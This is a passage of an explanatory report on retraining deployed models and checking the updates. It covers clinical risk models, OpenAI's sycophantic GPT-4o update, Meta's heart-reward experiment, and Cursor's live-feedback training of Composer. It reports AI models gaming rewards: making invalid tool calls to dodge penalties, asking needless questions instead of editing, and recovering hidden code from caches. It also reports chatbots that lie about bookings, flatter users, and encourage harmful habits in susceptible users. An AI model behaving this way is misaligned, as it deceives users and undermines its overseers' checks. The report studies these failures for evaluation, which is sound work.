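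The system can also abstain, leaving the doctor to decide without a prediction, and each abstention counts as a fixed loss. Feng proved that the average loss stays below this fixed loss plus a margin. The margin in the simulations was 60% of the fixed loss, so the guarantee was fairly loose, but the method performed better than guaranteed. It was as good as the best fixed strategy in all four simulations, including two in which the population changed. On ten years of intensive care records from Boston, approving every retrained model gave an average loss of 0.075, slightly better than the method's 0.08. As in the 2019 simulations, the protection led to slightly worse results when the updates were good.

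A different approach is to restrict what an update can change. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, left the original model in place and learned a small correction to its output:

log-odds of the outcome = θ₀ + θ₁ × (original model's score) + θ₂ × (refitted model's score)

The method uses Bayesian updating to estimate the coefficients after each new outcome or small batch of outcomes. Without the last term, it recalibrates the intercept and slope. Adding the last term lets the correction shift weight towards a newer model that predicts well, and back towards the original if the newer one deteriorates.

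Feng and colleagues define two kinds of regret. Type I regret is the average extra loss from updating instead of leaving the model alone, and it corresponds to harm from bad updates. Type II regret is the average shortfall compared with the best corrections that anyone could have chosen in hindsight, and it corresponds to updating too slowly. For the simpler of their two methods, the limit on Type I regret grows in proportion to

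(d/T) × log(1 + T/d)

where d is the number of coefficients and T the number of outcomes. With 500 outcomes, the expression is 0.022 for two coefficients and 0.106 for 15, nearly five times as much. This agrees with the lung transplant replay, in which changing one or two numbers was much safer than changing 15. The limit holds however the population changes, even if an adversary chooses the data.

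The researchers tested the methods by predicting which patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease across 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco. They chose settings that limited Type I regret to at most 5% of the original model's initial loss. A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration index of 0.

| Method | Calibration index | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never updated | 1.526 | 0.904 |
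| Recalibration, simpler method | 0.693 | 0.906 |
| Recalibration, method that expects change | 0.450 | 0.907 |
| Continual refitting alone | 0.657 | 0.924 |
| Original and refitted models combined, simpler method | 0.429 | 0.924 |

Combining the models kept the better ranking from refitting, improved calibration, and added a guarantee that refitting alone doesn't have. But the guarantee covers only the average over the whole period. In simulations where the refitted model suddenly deteriorated, the combined predictions also got worse before recovering. The guarantee doesn't protect a particular group of patients unless that group has its own correction. It also depends on accurate outcome data, and becomes too weak to be useful when the correction has many coefficients. A reward model with billions of parameters could get this kind of protection only for a small correction to its scores,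 not for retraining the whole model.

### Reusing a test set

Under the 2019 rules, every test uses newly collected data. A developer with little good test data may want to reuse an old set, as with an anchor set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who learned only whether each version passed but used those answers to tune the model to a test set of 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. When each of 50 proposals was tested at the 10% significance level, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

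A simple correction accounts for every sequence of tests the developer might have followed. With 15 pass-or-fail results, there are 32,767 possible tests, so dividing a 10% error rate equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each. This protects against overfitting but blocks many good updates. Feng and colleagues therefore reassigned a successful test's share of the error rate to later tests and accounted for how similar the versions were. In their most effective method, the developer specifies in advance how it would normally generate updates. The closer the real updates are to that plan, the less correction they need. In a simulation where most proposed updates were good, this method approved an average of 5.5 updates out of 15, compared with two for the simple correction, and the final AUC was 0.80 instead of 0.75.

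### When the test data change too

Adding fresh cases to a test set keeps it relevant, but a change in score may then come from the model or from the cases. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, separate the two by running the old version on the new data as well. The authors work at the FDA. They define

learning = new version on new data − old version on new data

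potential = old version on old data − old version on new data

The overall change in score equals learning minus potential. Suppose the old version scored 0.80 on the old data and 0.70 on the new data, and the new version scores 0.78 on the new data. The reported score has fallen by 0.02, but learning is 0.08, so the update clearly improved performance on the new data, which is harder.

The third measure, retention, is the new version's average score on earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones. Low retention is a concern if patients like those in the old sets still use the device. In an experiment with chest X-rays, the main score fell slightly when images from a new population arrived, but learning and retention both rose. Someone who looked only at the main score might have rejected a good update.

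*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict between automated checks. It replayed 12 updates of a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, scoring each version from 0 to 1 by how well its outline overlapped with the correct one. On a fixed test set, a new version had to score at least 0.676, which was 0.05 below a reference model, and no lower than the last released version. Version 7 scored 0.742. The system rejected the next five versions, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723. All five would have passed the fixed limit alone, or a Reset-style comparison that allowed a loss of 0.05 at each step.

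Allowing no loss from the last release prevents bio-creep on that measure, but the system compared average scores without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. A version with a lucky score could therefore cause the system to reject equally good successors. Scores on incoming batches of scans rose from 0.892 for version 7 to 0.931 for version 11. The rejected versions may have been better for newer patients, or the later batches, which contained different patients, may have been easier. Running version 7 on those later batches, as the measure of learning requires, would have helped to show which explanation was right.

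## A ChatGPT update that added user ratings to the reward

A hospital can check a risk model against its record of which patients died, but people rarely record the outcome of a chatbot's advice, encouragement or opinions. Companies therefore look for a substitute, and users' ratings are free and plentiful. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

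Sycophancy is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's staff changed this reward by hand, but the case is still relevant to self-updating reward models because an automatic process with the same ratings and numerical checks would also have released the update.

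### How a new signal can reverse a preference

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

OpenAI has not published its reward weights or exact formula, but the honest and flattering answers from the first section show what can happen if the total is a weighted sum. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the general reward model and the flattering answer scores 0.5, while their predicted user ratings are 0.4 and 0.9. If the general model keeps a weight of 1 and the developer adds the ratings with weight w, the flattering answer gets the higher total when 0.5 × w is more than 0.3, so when w is above 0.6.

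| Change to the reward | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Add ratings with weight 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Add ratings with weight 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Retrain the general model, which now gives the flattering answer 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Add ratings with weight 0.5 and retrain the general model | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The general model lost influence because another signal now counteracted it, even though its own weight did not fall in any row. The last three rows show how two changes can each pass a separate test but reverse the result when combined.

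OpenAI gives a similar explanation. The update combined several changes, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, fresher data, and better use of memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

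This is plausible but not proven. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same model trained without the ratings. Its two accounts also differ slightly. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something it already used to shape its models, but in the later post it called the feedback an additional signal. In a note on the later post, the programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years.

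### The same trade-off in Meta's chatbot

Unlike OpenAI, Meta has published figures on the effect of adding user feedback to the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would mark an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight on hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

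| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts therefore said goodbye repeatedly, even to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

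About one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. That is a small gain for a 16% loss of helpfulness, and the signal comes only from the few users who leave hearts.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the hearts users gave. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the model already predicted hearts accurately and hearts were the wrong thing to predict.

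Han and colleagues suggest instead counting hearts only if the helpfulness score is high enough. With a threshold of 0.7 on the general model, the flattering answer would lose to the honest one however much users liked it.

### What OpenAI's checks found

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and its article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds some details to the company's account.

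| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on prepared questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | High enough to reach live testing |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users liked the new version and returned more often |
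| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some said it felt "slightly off" |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Did not exist |

An A/B test gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old version. OpenAI's test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The FDA raises the same problem when it asks whether a device and its reference standard make the same mistakes.

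The expert testers were the only check that pointed to the fault, but their warning was vague. OpenAI writes that it had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The accounts agree that managers chose to rely on the good numbers despite the experts' unease.

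A test was feasible. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Staff monitored it over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This reduced the problem quickly but could not eliminate it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the sycophantic model for up to five days.

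The March version that OpenAI had just restored was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had caused the problem, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. The company did not want to go back further and lose improvements in maths, science and coding. If the ratings signal was new in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it could not have known which of its saved checkpoints did not have the problem.

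### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and it did so for its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. On prepared conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

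These improvements are large, but they are weaker evidence if OpenAI measured them with the same scoring method it used in training, because the policy may have learned behavior that the method misses. OpenAI does not specify whether it used the same method. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an outside study, found less progress on a related measure. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the earlier turns of conversations from an experiment and measured how often they endorsed the user's actions. Both models scored much closer to a chatbot made sycophantic for the experiment than to one made to avoid sycophancy.

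Sycophancy results depend heavily on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which mainly measures agreement with users' factual claims, and as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures social sycophancy. Both tests might miss a chatbot that selects points favoring the user's view, since everything it says could be true and polite. In the experiments of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot was about 14 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it supported the user's initial leaning.

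OpenAI has since published less about sycophancy. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives no sycophancy score, and neither does the safety section of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The company may still run the test internally. Both cards report tests for emotional reliance in long simulated conversations that change in response to the model's answers, so OpenAI has kept its promise of better offline evaluations in that respect.

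OpenAI also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it keeps this promise. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on tests about self-harm, and OpenAI released it after reviewing live experiments and finding no increase in undesirable answers. Looking for undesirable answers was a better check than asking whether users liked the model, but OpenAI again gave good live results more weight than bad results from another test.

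There is some evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise to announce even subtle changes. When it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in August 2025, it announced the change and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. Users can now choose among several personalities, as OpenAI promised. It is unclear whether OpenAI introduced the opt-in "alpha" test it had proposed.

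OpenAI's most important promise about the reward was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the company has "changed how we use feedback", but not how much weight user ratings now have or whether they are still part of the reward. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether users return, one of the measures that favoured the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A year later, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* described OpenAI as putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

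### Models that target susceptible users

Some months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown the danger of training on user ratings. The researchers repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that it had booked the ticket. When users wondered whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because the simulated users enjoyed the experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot's advice changed the data used to train it, much as treatment changed the records of intensive care patients.

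In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible, meaning those users would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

This kind of harm barely shows up in averages. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2% of users, its overall rate of good behaviour falls by only two percentage points, and someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests and found no difference between their chatbot and the original. Real vulnerable groups may be even smaller. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a random sample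 of 1,000 users has about a 50% chance of including none of them.

Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another AI model worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip.

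The study's main weakness is that language models played the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. It shows what training can do if such users exist, but doesn't show how common they are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real conversations. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate.

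Sharma and colleagues measured potential harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. The people who submit ratings may also not be typical users. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It too sometimes preferred the riskier answer, so removing thumbs-up data from the reward would not necessarily solve the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction that prevents training from increasing agreement with users' views, while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

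### Why approval alone makes a poor trigger

An audit trigger that forces a review whenever users' approval falls would not have stopped the April update, because approval rose in the A/B test. It would also have missed the decline in Meta's chatbot, whose most heavily trained version received the most hearts and had the lowest helpfulness score.

Approval is still worth monitoring. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and complaints after the release helped staff recognize the problem within two days. An unusually large rise in approval could also trigger a review, although many rises will reflect real improvements. But good ratings alone should never override a warning from another source. At least one measure that can stop a release must be something that pleasing users cannot improve, such as accuracy on questions with known answers, and the company must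 check it separately for the users most likely to reward bad advice.

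## A coding assistant retrained on its users every five hours

Programmers give feedback on a coding assistant's work by keeping, rewriting or deleting its code, even if they never rate it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, collects this feedback and uses it to retrain its own coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. On March 26, 2026, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor described the method, which they call "real-time RL" (reinforcement learning).

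### Learning when to stay silent

Cursor first used the method on Tab, its code-completion tool, and released the resulting model in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and has to decide whether the prediction is worth showing. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

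0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so Tab should show it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15 on average, so Tab should show nothing. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

To improve the model, Cursor estimates how to change its parameters from the average, over many actions, of

reward × gradient of log π(action)

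where π(action) is the probability that the model gave to what it did. Actions with positive rewards become more likely, and actions with negative rewards become less likely. The estimate is valid only if the actions came from the version now in training, since an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can work out the next improvement. This requirement explains the speed of the cycle better than any need to keep up with changing tastes.

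The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, but users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they were interrupted less and still accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

### The five-hour cycle

Composer does bigger jobs than Tab. It edits several files, runs commands and asks the user questions. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. Their cycle uses real people instead:

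1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions and converts them into reward signals.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint behind Auto, the setting that chooses a model for the user.

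The retraining cycle includes a benchmark, CursorBench, on which the model cannot directly raise its score by pleasing users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and the median request is only 390 characters long. Composer 1 scored 38.0%, Composer 1.5 44.2% and Composer 2 61.3%. Separate tests check how the model handles interruptions and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question.

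CursorBench has some weaknesses as a release check. Engineers at an AI company may work differently from its customers. Cursor also replaces the tasks as its product changes, so the 48.6% it reports for a later model on version 4.1 is not comparable with Composer 2's score on version 3. Jackson and colleagues do not define a significant regression. With several releases a day, even a rare error in the check will let some bad versions through.

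### What the A/B test measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on users of Auto and reported three changes.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues do not report how many people took part, how long the test lasted or how uncertain the results are. Even a large test can be imprecise. When Han and colleagues measured a 9.7% rise in hearts at Meta, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 1% to 19%. Cursor's figures may well be more precise, since users keep edits far more often than they leave hearts, but outsiders cannot check.

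The measures also leave out whether the code was correct, secure or easy to maintain. A programmer may keep a faulty edit because it appears to work, or stop using Composer without complaining. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, so the test probably measured something close to what training had already optimized. OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update had the same weakness.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

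The first case of reward hacking involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

Under the formula for updating the model, this could happen without any planning. Examples with broken calls are discarded and drop out of the average, so nothing makes those calls less likely. Penalties for failed attempts do make valid calls less likely, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more common. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than having the example discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If each now earns −1, any attempt with some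 chance of success is better. Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor found this hack.

In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a change, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate, but Cursor has not published the new rule.

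This hack could have looked like progress in the A/B test. Suppose Composer makes 100 edits, and users keep 72 of the 80 easy ones and 8 of the 20 risky ones, or 80% overall. If Composer asks questions instead of making the risky edits, users keep 72 of 80. The share kept rises to 90%, but users get eight fewer useful edits. Jackson and colleagues published a chart of Composer's editing rate over time, but not the rate for each version in the A/B test.

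Tab's reward of zero for doing nothing was deliberate and sensible, because silence doesn't interrupt the programmer. Composer's users have asked for something, so doing nothing leaves their request unmet. A small penalty for questions could fix this. With the same rewards of 1 and −1 and no penalty, Composer would do better to edit whenever its chance of success was above 50%. A penalty of 0.2 for asking would lower that threshold to 40%, but a larger one would encourage the over-eager editing that Cursor also wants to avoid. To set the penalty, someone has to decide how annoying a needless question is compared with a wrong edit.

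### Whether users catch the cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in a live product but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each hack becomes in effect "a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This is true by definition, but both hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

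Users can expose a hack only if they notice the fault and Cursor counts their reaction. Someone whose task failed after a broken tool call would probably notice, but Cursor was discarding those examples. A single clarifying question looks reasonable, and the problem is visible only across many conversations. In the one case where Cursor disclosed how it found the hack, it credited monitoring and did not mention user complaints.

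The argument is weakest for faults that appear late. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose 90% of quick fixes and 85% of careful ones survive that hour, but a fifth of the surviving quick fixes fail a month later. The reward would favour quick fixes even though only 72% of them last. A user might never react to a security flaw. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. That should help with obvious failures, but a finished result can also hide mistakes.

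Cheating is also easier to catch in simulations than the argument implies. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild features removed from a codebase. In one case, Composer recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor diagnosed both with agentic monitoring tools, whereas a customer who received working code might have had no reason to complain.

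### Who sets the standard

Cursor's staff edit the reward by hand while the policy keeps changing, and the Composer 2 report describes the same division of labour in simulated training. Staff watched for new habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and occasionally added rewards to discourage them. They also penalized unnecessary effort with the formula

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

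where x is a weighted total of the model's tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q control the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, the penalty is x/(1 + x). The first unit of effort then costs 0.5 and the tenth costs about 0.01, so the model has a strong reason to be quick on easy tasks but can keep working on hard ones. Cursor did not publish its values for k and q, which determine how strict the rule is.

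Even when humans control the reward, the standard can still shift, because users supply the data. If users come to trust Composer and check its edits less carefully, they will keep more of them, and the same code will earn a higher reward. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Each organization's habits, good or bad, would then shape its own model, which would have less data than the shared version.

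### Other companies' loops

GitHub has had similar trouble choosing what to reward in Copilot, an older coding assistant. It originally optimized Copilot's completions for acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then produced long completions padded with comments, so GitHub penalized unnecessary comments. Counting retained characters might not have caught this fault, because a programmer may not bother to delete a harmless comment.

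For Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature much like Tab, GitHub uses a slower process. A large reasoning model grades the suggestions during training, and staff routinely revise its grading criteria. Live users are involved only at the end, when GitHub tests promising candidates on a small share of requests. GitHub tested nearly 30 candidates over the summer of 2025 and rejected them all before releasing a new model in November. In its A/B test, that model showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions overall. Users also hid suggestions at a 25.6% lower rate, so the model was probably less distracting, but the acceptance rate alone exaggerates the improvement.

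*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained its CodeBuddy completion model without any reward, by teaching it to reproduce the code that users eventually left in place. The software waits until the programmer has finished with a gap in the code, then takes whatever fills the gap as the right answer. Another AI model trims this answer to a suitable length, and a verifier removes doubtful examples. Over five months, the acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The researchers kept improving the process throughout, so the gain did not come only from collecting more data.

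Dong and colleagues call their measures "un-gamifiable", which is too strong, since a model can raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less. But CodeBuddy did not improve merely by suggesting less, because AI-generated code also rose from 35.2% to 38.3% of all the code users wrote. When too many training examples had "suggest nothing" as the right answer, the model suggested code too rarely, much as Composer had, so the researchers limited these to one for every ten examples with code in their main training set. They also acknowledge that the code users end up with may be a quick hack rather than a good solution.

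### What the companies have documented

All these companies have published more about their methods than about individual changes.

| Product | What the company disclosed | What is missing from its account |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Both hacks, three A/B results, a chart of the editing rate | The full reward, the dates of its revisions, test results for each five-hourly checkpoint |
| Tab | A simplified reward, two results for one release | The actual reward, results for the versions in between |
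| Copilot's next edit suggestions | Three measures for each of three releases, the approximate number of rejected candidates | The grading criteria and their revisions |
| CodeBuddy | The steps for preparing data, monthly results | The date and effect of each change to those steps |

GitHub's results for each release are the most useful to an outsider, although its slower schedule makes them easier to produce. Meta published the weight of each reward in its experiment with hearts, which Cursor has not done for Composer. A programmer who noticed that Composer had begun to ask more questions could not learn from Cursor's post which checkpoint introduced the change or when the company corrected it.

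It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. The announcement of Composer 2.5, which Cursor was still serving on November 5, 2026, according to outages.live's *Cursor* (2026), does not mention it. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and by the end of November the product had become Grok Build, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Programmers' data are now also used to train models for other work. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, for tasks that include finance and law. According to handyai's *Model Drop*, its training data included trillions of tokens of developers' interactions, and it was released in July without a model card, the document that usually reports a model's tests and limits.

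## Experiments in which the reward model is revised during training

Cursor's staff rewrote Composer's reward by hand, but in several recent experiments the reward changes as part of training, under rules the researchers fixed in advance. Product companies rarely have an independent way to check whether a revised reward still favours better answers, but most of these experiments include one.

### From human comparisons to self-grading

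*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes iterated online RLHF, a procedure in which Anthropic retrained its reward model in rounds. In each round, people compared answers from the latest policies, the reward model was trained on the new comparisons, and the next policy was trained on the revised scores. The aim was to keep the reward model accurate as the policy improved. Anthropic collected comparisons on several saved versions of the policy at once, which helped keep the answers varied.

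Meta took a similar approach with Llama 2 in 2023. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the method with significant gains at both companies, but notes that neither fully disclosed its data and training details. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that the procedure is slow and expensive because every round needs new human labels.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of retraining the reward model and optimizing the policy, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human preferences. The policy exploited the reward model less after each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the exploitation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option, although it limited how far the policy could be optimized.

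In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) replaced human graders with the model being trained. The model, based on Llama 2 70B, answered questions and graded its own answers, and direct preference optimization then trained it to favour those with higher grades. After three rounds, it had become better at following instructions and at grading. It also beat an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model picks the better answer.

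### SAVE, a reward model that trains on its own grades

SAVE applies the same idea to a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues started with an open reward model of 3 billion parameters and added a second output, which predicts the average score that the current policy's answers to a question will get. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and the reward model scores them.
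2. SAVE subtracts the predicted average from each score and discards answers that are too close to it.
3. It labels the remaining answers good if they are above the average and bad if they are below.
4. The reward model trains to score the good answers higher and the bad ones lower, and updates its prediction of the average.
5. The policy trains on the revised scores.

Suppose the predicted average is 1.5 and four answers score 2.6, 1.7, 1.4 and 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.85, SAVE keeps only the answer scoring 2.6 as a good example and the one scoring 0.2 as a bad example. The cutoff falls during training, so answers with scores closer to the predicted average are used later.

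This loop uses no outside information about which answers are correct. If the reward model wrongly gives an answer a score of 2.6, the update raises that score further. The reward model can improve only if most of its confident grades are right and what it learns from them applies to harder cases.

Wang and colleagues tested the result on six benchmarks with known correct choices. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with answers from two policies.

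| Method | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed preference data | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Train on each group's highest- and lowest-scored answers | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Use the group's actual average as the dividing line | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The gain is small, at 0.3 to 0.9 points over further training on old data. SAVE improved on all six benchmarks with the stronger policy, but with the weaker one, accuracy on PPE Preference, which measures agreement with human preferences, fell from 68.4% to 67.5%. The 77.3% average with the stronger policy is the best of three results, as two other training algorithms averaged 76.8% and 76.5%.

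The fourth row is more worrying. Replacing SAVE's predicted average with the group's actual average lowered the reward model's benchmark score by about seven points, even though SAVE trains the prediction to match the actual average. The drop showed up on benchmarks that played no part in training, and the scores the reward model itself assigns would not have shown which version was failing.

### How a reward model confirms its own errors

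*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple kind of self-reward in which the policy answers a question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. Suppose the right answer is 15, but five of eight attempts give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. The five attempts that give 12 earn a reward of 1 and the two right ones earn 0, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong. Training then makes 12 more common, so its majority is larger the next time.

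If the majority is right, every reward is right. If it is wrong, the share of wrong rewards is

(share of attempts giving the majority answer) + (share giving the correct answer)

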